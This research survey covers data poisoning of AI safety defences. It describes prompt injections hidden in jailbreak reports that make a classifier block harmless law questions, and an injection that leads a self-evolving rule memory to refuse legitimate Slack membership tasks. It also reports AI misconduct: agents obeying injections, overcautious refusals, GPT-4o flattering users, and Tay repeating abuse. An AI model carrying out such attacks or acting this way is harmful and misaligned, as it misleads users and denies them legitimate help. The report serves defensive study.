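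The evidence is much stronger for attacks on a narrow target than for attacks on ordinary messages in general. According to the abstract and introduction, 1% poisoning produced false positive rates of up to 100% on chosen targets. For a broad range of harmless messages, the introduction gives a rate of up to 88%, but the caption to the relevant chart gives 39% to 50% at a poisoning rate of 5%. The paper does not reconcile these figures.

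The same route can also make a classifier pass real attacks, and in the group's tests it missed up to 96% of harmful requests.

### The false association

A classifier learns whatever separates the examples labelled unsafe from those labelled safe. Its developer hopes it will learn to detect harmful intent, but it can instead learn to detect a message's subject or format if that happens to match the labels. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

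A simple count shows why a narrow subject is so vulnerable. Suppose the classifier judged a message only by whether it was about law. If the training set contained $n_u$ law messages labelled unsafe and $n_s$ labelled safe, the best estimate of the chance that a new law message is unsafe would be

$$\frac{n_u}{n_u + n_s}$$

With 60 poisoned law questions, the estimate is 100% if there are no harmless law questions, 75% if there are 20, and 10% if there are 540. The harmless half of the training set was 3,000 casual conversations with ChatGPT, which probably included few questions like the ones in a professional law exam. The attacker needed only 60 examples because the training set contained hardly any counterexamples.

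The experiments on product names fit this explanation. When the poisoned examples were simple questions about ChatGPT, the classifier also blocked 70% of questions about Claude, presumably because it had learned to block questions about chatbots in general. When the researchers instead added the name "ChatGPT" to ordinary WildChat messages, that figure fell to 19%. The training data then contained similar messages with both labels, and the name was the main difference between them.

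Classifiers make mistakes like this even when nobody has poisoned them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) gives examples of current filters blocking harmless historical or medical discussions because they contained words such as "bomb" or "Nazi party". These filters are large language models, not lists of forbidden words, but they still react to surface patterns. A developer who saw a poisoned classifier blocking harmless messages could easily mistake the poisoning for an ordinary error.

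The number of poisoned examples doesn't fully explain the results, however. In the attack on ordinary messages, a 5% poisoning rate means about 300 poisoned examples against 3,000 harmless ones of the same kind. The formula gives such a message a 9% chance of being unsafe, which should be far too low to block it, yet the classifier blocked between 39% and 50% of these messages. It evidently generalized more broadly from the poisoned examples than their number justified.

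Huang's group therefore doubts that adding harmless data would be enough, and suggests it may have to outnumber the poison by orders of magnitude. Anthropic was more optimistic about correcting its own accidental overblocking of biology. The two views may be compatible. A few hundred harmless law questions could plausibly correct a classifier whose only other law questions were poisoned, but the developer would first have to know that law was the problem. Huang's group did not test this remedy.

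### Why ordinary tests miss it

The simulated developer trained the classifier until it scored at least 90% on held-out examples of each jailbreak technique. A classifier that blocks law questions can easily pass that test, because the test measures only how well it recognises attacks.

An overall false positive rate is not much more informative. If one in every 100 harmless messages to a service is about law, and the classifier starts to block 98% of those about law, the overall rate rises by only 0.98 percentage points. The unpoisoned classifier in Huang's study blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of ordinary messages, depending on the test set, so the increase could pass for normal variation. Anthropic's honest retraining raised false positives on biology questions by 3.6 points. The attack on software problems would have been even harder to see in an overall test, because it left the false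 positive rate on WildChat at 0%.

Peng's final step, adjusting the threshold, does not solve the problem either. It keeps the overall refusal rate steady, but an attack on a rare subject barely changes that rate. If an attack makes the classifier block many ordinary messages, the developer can raise the threshold to let them through, but more jailbreaks will also get through. Huang and colleagues list this outcome among the attacker's possible aims.

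Testing the classifier separately on each subject and format would reveal the damage immediately, since one that blocks 98 of 100 harmless law questions is plainly broken. But an attacker can pick any subject, format or company name, and no developer can test them all, so it is hard to choose what to test.

Users would notice the overblocking sooner, and lawyers who suddenly could not get answers would complain. Anthropic says it collects feedback on false positives and uses it to refine its classifiers, so an attack that affects many people is likely to be discovered eventually. The developer might still take a long time to trace the fault to a few reports among hundreds, and could blame an overcautious classifier instead.

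### Two defences and one that was left out

Huang's group first tried using a small Gemini model to check each report for injected instructions before it reached the variant writer. The model wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest reports and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. It did worse on some kinds of poison, missing 24.1% of the reports designed to block software problems and 18.5% of those aimed at multiple-choice questions.

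These rates would make the attack considerably harder. Of 18 poisoned reports, about two would get through and produce six or seven training examples, or about 0.1% of the training set. To get 18 through at the average rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175. The screening model would also flag about 34 of the roughly 880 honest reports. About a third of the 50 or so flagged reports would therefore be poisoned, and a person could read them all in an afternoon. The paper gives only the detection rates, so it is unclear how much harm the two remaining reports would do.

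Screening worked much better for rejecting poisoned reports than for repairing them. When the model tried to remove the injected text from reports it had correctly flagged, 35% came back empty and 56% still contained traces of the injection. At most 9% were usable without further work.

The second defence replaced the variant writer with Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist prompt injection. It did not follow the injected instructions, and the false positive rate on professional law fell from 98% to 0%. The group did not try this defence on any other target.

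Both results come from attacks that the researchers wrote by hand and did not adapt to the defence. A real attacker could keep rewriting the injection until it worked. Huang and colleagues cite research by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences that had reported near-complete protection. Huang's team did not try to break SecAlign, but they believe automated attacks could eventually take over any variant writer. In practice, an attacker may find it hard to adapt, because someone who reports a jailbreak does not normally see the variants written from it.

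An injection-resistant model might write worse variants. Huang's group suspects that specialised models would, but does not report how well the classifier trained on SecAlign's variants recognised new jailbreaks. Peng's results suggest the loss could be modest. Peng's group achieved its large gains with a Llama model of the same size, and about 40% fewer attacks still got through with the strongest variant writer it tried than with the weakest.

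The attack also depends heavily on the injection. When the researchers left it out and only worked a product's name into their reports, the classifier blocked between 6% and 9.5% of harmless questions about that product. That is far below 98%, but still more than a company would want. A reporter who can only choose the wording of a genuine jailbreak seems to have limited power over the classifier, at least at this dose.

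A more direct defence would be to check each variant before training on it. The variants are supposed to be jailbreaks, and a question about contract law plainly is not one. Huang and colleagues mention such a filter but did not test it. They worry that it would remove unusual attacks along with the poison, because a disguised jailbreak can look harmless. Their own check gives some idea of how many genuine attacks would be lost, since it failed to classify 10% of the unaltered reports as harmful. A developer who can generate thousands more variants in minutes might accept losing a tenth of the unpoisoned ones.

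Experiments by Huang's group show that the basic version of Rapid Response is insecure. They do not establish the group's broader claim that such a system cannot combine fast adaptation, good performance on harmless messages and resistance to poisoned data. SecAlign stopped the one attack the group tried it on without any obvious loss of speed, and the group did not test whether checking the variants would do the same.

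### From the experiment to a real service

Huang and colleagues attacked a simulation they built from Peng's published code, an open classifier and commercial Gemini models. They did not test any production system. Before publishing, they told the organisations they thought might be affected and received approval. One author lists an affiliation with Anthropic and another with Google DeepMind, but the paper does not report how either company's own classifiers would respond.

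Unlike the simulated classifier, Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers examine the model's outputs as well as users' messages. Anthropic also trains them on synthetic examples of prohibited and permitted uses, which it generates from a written list of rules. If those examples include plenty of harmless biology, an attacker would find it harder to make the classifiers block the whole subject. Subjects unrelated to weapons, such as law, might be less protected if the harmless examples rarely cover them.

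It is also harder to submit reports to Anthropic than the simulation assumes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a bounty programme in which approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. But it says it can "monitor and train on their jailbreak efforts", a phrase broad enough to include failed attempts. If Anthropic trained on those, a poisoned prompt would not have to work as a jailbreak to enter the training data.

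On average, more than 100 hackers take part each month. If 100 hackers each contributed the same number of attacks, two of them would supply 2% of the reports, the same share as Huang's attacker had. Poisoning those reports would be risky, because Anthropic could trace the prompts to accounts whose owners had signed an agreement.

Attacks can also reach Anthropic from people who have not signed anything, because its contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. An attacker could post a poisoned one and wait for the company to find it. Monitoring of users' conversations is another possible source, but its role is unclear. The February report says the company had given this monitoring a lower priority because the results were not useful enough. A later page on the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026, again lists monitoring among the safeguards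 and says the classifiers may change in response to feedback.

Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. The hackers get paid for finding attacks that the new classifier misses, so they have no reason to look for harmless questions that it has started to block.

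## Can a defence learn the wrong lesson from a genuine attack?

Some defences write security rules instead of retraining a model. They store the rules in a memory and add them to an agent's instructions when a similar request arrives. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) contrasts these memory-based defences with ones that retrain the filter, and points out that a memory can record an attack only after someone has tried it. Attackers can therefore influence what the memory contains.

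Written rules raise the same problem as retraining, because outsiders still supply the attacks and software still has to work out from one or a few examples what else to block. Huang's group made a retrained classifier block harmless law questions, and a badly worded rule can have a similar effect. A rule can also take effect from the next request, which leaves little time to check it. But a person can read a bad rule and delete it, whereas the effect of one bad example is hard to remove from a model's weights.

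### From an attack to a rule

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name (SED) that learns from successful attacks. After an agent finishes a task, a language model called the judge reads the full record of the request, the agent's actions and what its tools returned. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, it describes what went wrong and quotes the evidence. SED stores nothing from tasks that the judge classifies as harmless.

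SED then makes another call to a language model, which writes up to three rules from the harmful record. Each rule has a scope, a list of signs to look for and a list of responses. SED compares the new rules with those it already has, merges duplicates, and groups related rules under a more general one. It enforces the general rule along with the specific ones, to catch variants that the specific ones miss.

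When a request $x$ arrives, SED scores each stored rule $p$ by how closely its text resembles the request:

$$s(x,p) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(p)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ converts a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine is higher when two lists point in similar directions. SED takes up to three high-scoring rules, adds the general rules above them, and puts them all in the agent's instructions as mandatory rules. A single rule can therefore affect many requests. In one test, SED wrote 12 rules from 17 recorded attacks and retrieved one of those rules 303 times.

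SED works well against the attacks it was built for. In AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents do office tasks while reading text that may contain hidden instructions, SED cut the success rate of prompt injections against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49% to 0.42%. The agent still completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, the same as without SED.

### One injection about channel membership

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tried to make SED learn an overly broad rule from a real attack. They used AgentDojo's simulation of Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent was a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged the episodes and wrote the rules.

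Noor and Jiang also changed how SED decides what to learn from. They report that SED's released code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's answer key, which a real service would not have, so they used the judge's verdict instead. If Le's group used the answer key for its AgentDojo results, those results don't show how false alarms by the judge would affect SED.

The attacker hid an instruction in content the agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly labelled the episode harmful. SED should have learned to ignore requests for membership changes in untrusted text. Instead, it could write a rule that treated any membership change as unsafe.

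Noor and Jiang then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as inviting a user or adding someone to a channel. They repeated the whole experiment ten times. The agent completed all 50 tasks without the membership attack in its memory, but only 18 with it. In every run with the attack in memory, it refused at least one legitimate request. The comparison memory already contained an ordinary injection, so the loss came from this particular attack rather than from having learned anything at all.

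Nothing else appeared to be wrong. The agent still completed every unrelated task, and SED blocked the original injection in all 60 trials. Without any rules, the injection had worked in all six places where the researchers hid it.

The success rate was 36% in the first batch of ten runs and 52% in the second, because the model's answers varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Noor and Jiang calculate 95% confidence intervals of 24% to 50% for the first batch and 38% to 65% for the second. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since each batch repeats the same five tasks rather than sampling 50 different ones. But every poisoned run in both batches did worse than the clean runs.

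The damage was so narrow partly because of how SED retrieves rules. A rule about membership closely resembles requests about membership, so SED tends to retrieve it for those requests and not for others. An average can hide such a narrow loss, as with the blocked law questions. Le's group aims for SED to keep the average success rate on ordinary tasks within a chosen margin of the rate without SED. With a margin of 2%, SED could still meet that goal if success on membership tasks fell from 100% to 36%, as long as they made up no more than about 3% of the total.

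One poisoned episode was enough to broaden the rule, and more episodes did not broaden it further. The rule stayed in memory. As the agent handled more harmless requests, its success on membership tasks recovered to roughly 60–65%, but it still had trouble adding several people at once. SED can revise rules that perform badly, which may explain the partial recovery.

### What the attacker needs

The attack can't start unless the agent obeys the first injection, because otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried two injections, one in Slack and one in a banking simulation, on three other current models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 resisted both injections in all eight trials of each. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in banking, but the paper's table has no Slack result for it.

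These models may still obey other injections. In tests by Le and colleagues, Kimi K3 without a defence followed hidden instructions in 41% of attempts on customer-management tasks. An attacker who found an injection that worked could presumably start the same process, although neither group tested this. SED's rules would make this harder because they block most injections of the kinds it has already seen. A new kind would be more likely to get through, and SED would then write a new rule from it.

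The evidence covers one defence and mainly one kind of action. The attack also worked on another model, gpt-oss-120b, but less consistently, because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule. For that model, Noor and Jiang counted only the two tasks it could reliably do without the poison, and reported 44% success after poisoning. Two tasks in ten runs would make 20 attempts, but 44% of 20 is 8.8, so they must have counted differently from how the paper describes.

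Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED failed:

- The researchers tried to get an injected instruction copied into a rule, but the rule writer described the attack without repeating the instruction.
- They added memories to crowd out a useful rule, but SED continued to retrieve it because it was still the most relevant.
- They supplied related rules in the hope that SED would combine them into an unsafe one, and SED kept or strengthened the protection.
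- They put false claims of a successful attack into what the tools returned, and the judge was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They split a harmful act into steps that each looked harmless, and the judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

The first failure contrasts with Huang's attack, in which the variant writer often followed instructions hidden in a report. SED's task may be safer because the model has to write a rule against the attack, not more text like it. The model may also have mattered, since the DeepSeek model that wrote SED's rules resisted injections when it served as the agent. There were too few trials to conclude that direct attacks are impossible.

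### False alarms without an attacker

SED can also learn a bad rule without being attacked, which Noor and Jiang call self-poisoning. The judge sometimes labelled harmless but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague from the same company or summarising a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it. SED can then write a rule against similar actions. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

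Le's group had already seen something similar on AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless versions of multi-step tasks. SED wrote 14 rules from 11 harmful episodes. With those rules frozen, the agent's score on the harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. Le's group explains that some legitimate tasks include steps that look harmful by themselves, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marks the episode as harmful, and SED's new rules then block similar tasks.

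The further loss was only 1.6 points, but an attacker could also exploit these false alarms. Someone who found a harmless request that the judge regularly flagged by mistake could submit it and cause SED to write a rule in response. This might work even on models that resist injections, because the agent would not have to obey one. Neither group tested this.

### Agents that learn from success

Agents that store lessons about how to do their work can overgeneralise in the same way. *OEP* (2026) describes an attack that gives an agent experiences that are correct in one case but mislead it in others. When the agent reflects on them, it can draw rules that are too cautious or too general. The researchers tested the attack on school mathematics, medical questions and tool use, where the aim was to run up the agent's costs. Checking that each experience is accurate would not stop this attack,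 because the error comes from applying it to other cases.

*SkillPoison* (2026) uses successful experiences to corrupt the reusable skills that an agent writes for itself. As Noor and Jiang summarise it, the attacker removes the conditions under which an action was appropriate, and the agent later does harm by using the skill where those conditions don't hold. They also describe work by Luo and others in which an attacker who could only send queries planted a backdoor in an agent's skills. SED's broad membership rule also lacked a condition (who had asked for the change), but it made the agent refuse when it should have acted.

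### Narrowing a rule before storing it

Noor and Jiang tested two remedies. The first gives the rule writer a matched harmless example along with the attack, to show what the rule should still allow. Someone has to choose this example, which here would be a legitimate request to change a channel's membership.

The second remedy, a broadness check, tests each new rule before SED stores it. It looks for rules that restrict actions, such as adding or inviting people, regardless of who asked for them. A model writes eight legitimate requests for the same general kind of action as in the attack, and a model judges whether the rule would block any of them. If the rule is too broad, the rule writer narrows it and the check runs again, up to twice. The new version must still detect the original attack. If no version passes, SED keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack and logs the case.

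The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks completed. The figures for Nemotron come from the second batch, where success without a remedy was 52%.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the broadness check | 88% | 60% |
| No membership attack | 100% | 100% |

Neither remedy let the injection through in any of 60 trials on either model. The difference between 82% and 88% is too small to show which remedy is better, and the order is reversed on gpt-oss. But with the broadness check, Nemotron added several people at once in eight of ten runs, compared with three of ten with a single matched example.

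Across the ten Nemotron runs, the check left 15 rules unchanged because they were already narrow enough, narrowed nine others and failed to narrow one. Correcting a rule's wording does not solve the whole problem, because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule clearly allowed it. Noor and Jiang designed the check around membership and invitations. A check for payments or file deletion would need different conditions and has not been tested.

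Matched examples could also come from the agent's ordinary work. The guardrail instructions in *FORK* (2026) treat legitimate tasks the agent has completed as counterexamples to overbroad security rules. Developers would not have to choose an example for every attack, but an action the agent has rarely performed would have few counterexamples.

### Storing both sides of the boundary

The matched example follows the design in *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system that stores the conditions for blocking an attack together with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless request. Even without poisoning, removing the paired learning process raised the false refusal rate (the share of harmless requests refused) from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for which Choi's group wrote harmless counterparts, and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm.

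Choi and colleagues also tried to poison the memory. They let it learn from 80 harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts, then added poisoned interactions at rates of 10% and 20%, apparently measured against that initial set. The attacker could control the feedback but not write to the memory directly. One attack presented harmful requests as safe, to let jailbreaks through, and the other presented safe requests as harmful, to cause refusals.

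At 20%, the first attack raised the jailbreak success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%. It also raised false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%, which its designers had not intended. The second attack raised false refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. At 10%, neither attack achieved its aim. Membrane retrieved the poisoned entries for at most 7.5% of requests, and a model that checks the relevance of retrieved entries discarded more than a third of those entries.

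These figures are not directly comparable with SED's, though they may look much better. Choi's group averaged false refusals over a broad set of harmless prompts, while Noor and Jiang looked only at the kind of task the attacker had targeted.

An attacker who can write directly to Membrane's memory does far more damage. At 20% poisoning, this raised false refusals to 32.1%, though jailbreaks still hardly ever succeeded. When Choi's group gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval, false refusals returned to 10.8%. This protection depends on knowing which entries someone has vetted. SED wrote the harmful rule itself, so the protection would not have helped against that attack if entries from SED's own learning process had counted as vetted.

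## Has this happened to deployed systems?

The attacks described so far were laboratory demonstrations. People have also deliberately fed false material to live systems that learn from it, mainly spam filters and antivirus software. In 2025, users' ratings helped change ChatGPT's behaviour, apparently without any attacker.

### Did Tay learn from its users?

Tay is probably the best-known example of users corrupting a chatbot. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies the episode as data poisoning. According to the ATLAS entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users exploited a "repeat after me" command to add abuse to that data, which Tay then repeated to people who had not asked for it.

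Microsoft's statements at the time were vaguer. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that a group of people had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability in Tay. The company did not disclose what the vulnerability was, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

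Tay is a confirmed case of coordinated abuse but only a possible case of poisoning. The Hacker News reported that some of the offensive tweets came from a command that made Tay repeat a user's words, which requires no learning, while others were Tay's own. Tay may have learned to write those from its users, but a chatbot can also produce offensive replies because of what it was trained on before release. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. That could mean that Tay stored information about each user, not that Microsoft retrained it for everyone.

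### Spammers who vote on their own mail

The evidence from email is much clearer. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe in *The War Against Spam* how Gmail learned from clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Google used the clicks, along with automatic classification, to give each sender a reputation score, and Gmail immediately labelled mail from senders with very low scores as spam. The clicks also helped train Gmail's filtering rules. Many users rarely looked in their spam folders, so honest "Not Spam" clicks were scarce, which presumably gave each dishonest one more influence.

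Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider in *Spam or ham?* and found that spammers were using bots to control other people's email accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter treated that spam as legitimate, so the spammers could send from the same addresses for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

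The most demanding attack in the earlier example of capped accounts required 4,250 accounts. Spammers together evidently controlled far more than that, although no single spammer necessarily did. Their accounts had also been taken from real people, so checking each account for a genuine history would not have stopped the votes.

Google has described similar attacks on Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large-scale attempts to mislead the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that attackers try this, but he doesn't say whether any of the attempts worked. In a laboratory test, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.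 Gmail was a harder target because it combined several classifiers with sender reputations and other methods.

People also use ratings to harm others. Bursztein describes a group from the message board 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. He advises developers to assume that people will use any feedback mechanism to attack legitimate users and content. The CNN ratings affected a ranking, not a trained model, but the same motive could lead someone to try the product-name attack that Huang's group tested.

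### Harmless files that antivirus software learned to block

The closest precedent for poisoned attack reports comes from the antivirus industry. Antivirus companies receive too many suspicious files to examine by hand, so they use software to analyse them and write signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious programs. They also share files and verdicts, partly through VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products. A misleading submission can therefore cause a product to block a harmless program, much as Huang's group caused a classifier to block harmless law questions.

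Microsoft suffered such an attack in March 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that on 7 March the company's antivirus software began to identify a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malicious. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. The day before, someone had submitted hundreds of harmless files after inserting fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns into them.

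The two researchers' slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), explain the error. Microsoft's system correctly detected that someone had tampered with the files, because the fragments made them look like disguised malware, but the signature it wrote matched the harmless code around the fragments. Genuine printer software contained the same code, so Microsoft's product blocked that too.

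About 300 of these files arrived between 6 March and 12 April. From the end of April, Microsoft received about 2,000 more files of a different kind, which nearly caused another false detection. Two crafted files also got into the August test set of AV-Test, a company that compares antivirus products. Batchelder and Jia point out that this encouraged antivirus companies to add useless detections. Poison in a test set is especially awkward for a developer because a product can score better by making the mistake that the test should reveal.

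Other companies had similar trouble. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that misleading files arrived for about four years, usually in four waves a year. They stopped in early 2013, after the company had set up filters and improved its detection engine. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers. Kaspersky Lab said that an unknown party had tricked it in November 2012 into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform as malicious.

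Responsibility is disputed. In August 2015 Reuters published claims by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab that the company had secretly sabotaged its rivals for more than ten years, partly to punish them for copying its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Reuters had no evidence connecting the company to the printer incident, and Batchelder had told his staff not to try to identify the culprit.

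The evidence that antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts is better, because two of them tested for it. In 2010 Kaspersky Lab created harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had done the same. Reuters puts the number of files at 10, while Kaspersky Lab says it uploaded 20. The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of the products did a week later. AI developers who train on each other's jailbreak collections or classifier verdicts could spread a false label in the same way.

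MITRE ATLAS lists a later VirusTotal incident, dated 2020, but the evidence for it is thinner. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had used a tool to generate many variants of one sample and uploaded them. Several companies classified the variants as ransomware, although most would not run. According to the entry, the variants poisoned the data that companies used to train their detectors. The entry cites no references and describes no resulting error in any product, so it shows that someone submitted misleading files and companies accepted them, but it doesn't show that the files did damage.

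Security researchers had found this kind of weakness years earlier. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked software that uses suspicious network traffic to write signatures for detecting computer worms. One such program, Polygraph, reportedly still worked when 80% of the traffic was irrelevant. When the irrelevant traffic was designed to mislead the program, 50% was enough to prevent it from reliably producing useful signatures. A training method that tolerates many accidental errors can therefore fail when a smaller share of its data is deliberately misleading.

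### How ratings helped to make ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

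An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, training favours flattery when

$$2w > 1-w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The ratings in this example can carry less weight than the main signal and still push the model toward flattery, because users rate flattery above honesty by a wider margin than the main signal scores honesty above flattery. OpenAI does not give the real weights.

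The ratings may not have been the main cause of the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It was more cautious in its later account, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

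OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally had good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, in such trials, so this one partly measured what the new signal had trained the model to obtain. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

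By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

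The episode shows that ordinary user ratings can help change how a leading commercial model treats everyone. It does not show that a small group could do the same, because the signal combined ratings from ChatGPT's user base of about 500 million people a week. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings singled out a small minority of users, which would have been harder to notice than flattery directed at everyone.

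### Rigged votes in model rankings

Public rankings of chatbots also depend on strangers' judgements. On Chatbot Arena, a user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models. Each vote has the same parts as a preference pair, though its main purpose is to compare models, not to train them.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested how easily someone could promote a chosen model. Voting for the model whenever it appeared was slow, because it was in only about 1% of comparisons. But Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so votes between two other models can also change the chosen model's rank. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes, the group used this to raise a model's rank with only hundreds of rigged votes.

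*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker could manipulate the Chatbot Arena leaderboard with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the researchers could identify with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer. They worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, who already limited how fast people could vote and tried to detect bots and malicious users. The developers were also adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

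Both studies tested their attacks in simulations, so they do not show that anyone has rigged the real ranking this way. Chatbot Arena has published some of its conversations and votes, so developers can train on them. Neither study tested whether rigged votes would affect a model trained on this data. A ranking is probably easier to change than a trained model's behaviour, because a small shift in the votes can make two models with nearly equal scores swap places.

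### Is there a confirmed case in a large language model?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a large language model, or the classifier that protects it, through ratings, red-team data or attack reports. A 2025 demonstration that MITRE ATLAS added in July 2026 comes fairly close. Researchers at the security company Radware used a malicious email to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which affected the victim's later conversations. But this changed only what ChatGPT had stored for that user, not the model itself, so the instructions could not reach other users through training.

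How much the lack of cases proves depends on how likely the public would be to hear about one. Let $p$ be the probability that someone would have given, before looking for reports, that such an attack had happened. Let $q$ be the chance that a successful attack would have become public by now. If there are no reports, the probability falls to

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that an attack had happened, and that 90% of attacks would become public, should lower their estimate to 9% given the lack of reports. If they thought only 10% of attacks would become public, their estimate should fall only to 47%.

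For a backdoor, $q$ is probably low, because only the attacker may know the trigger. By contrast, Tay's tweets were public, Microsoft's customers called to complain about their printers, and GPT-4o flattered people all over the world. Damage to a safety classifier would be more visible than a backdoor but could be mistaken for an ordinary error. Security executives told Reuters they had the same difficulty with antivirus software, which blocks harmless files for many reasons.

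A developer that discovers an attack might not announce it, or might leave out the most important details. Microsoft did not explain how users had exploited Tay, and Bursztein described the attacks on Gmail without saying whether they had worked.

The lack of reports is still fairly good evidence against widespread, conspicuous poisoning, but weak evidence against a few hidden backdoors. People who poison a chatbot for attention would want others to know about it, and a crude attack would probably show up in the model's answers. Spammers also had an obvious way to make money from false votes, while it is less clear who would profit from secretly poisoning a chatbot today.

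## Which checks keep poisoned submissions out of training?

A developer can check a submission when it arrives, when someone labels it, when selecting training data, and during training. Researchers have tested some of the later checks experimentally, but support for the earlier ones comes mostly from argument and experience with spam.

### At intake

The simplest check is to limit how many submissions count from each account. With a limit of five, Hillel's attacker would have needed 40 accounts to get all 200 ratings counted. The limit works only if accounts are hard to get, so a developer might also ignore ratings from new accounts, or from those without a verified phone number or payment card. These rules make an attack harder but do not prevent it, because an attacker can take over real people's accounts, as the email spammers did.

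A cap excludes some honest feedback from new users and enthusiasts. The developer also has to apply the cap before removing the link between a rating and its author.

Monitoring can catch attackers who stay under the cap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list signs to look for:

- ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals
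- a sudden change in the mix of ratings from one region or range of internet addresses
- a single customer behind most of the bad results reported for a tool

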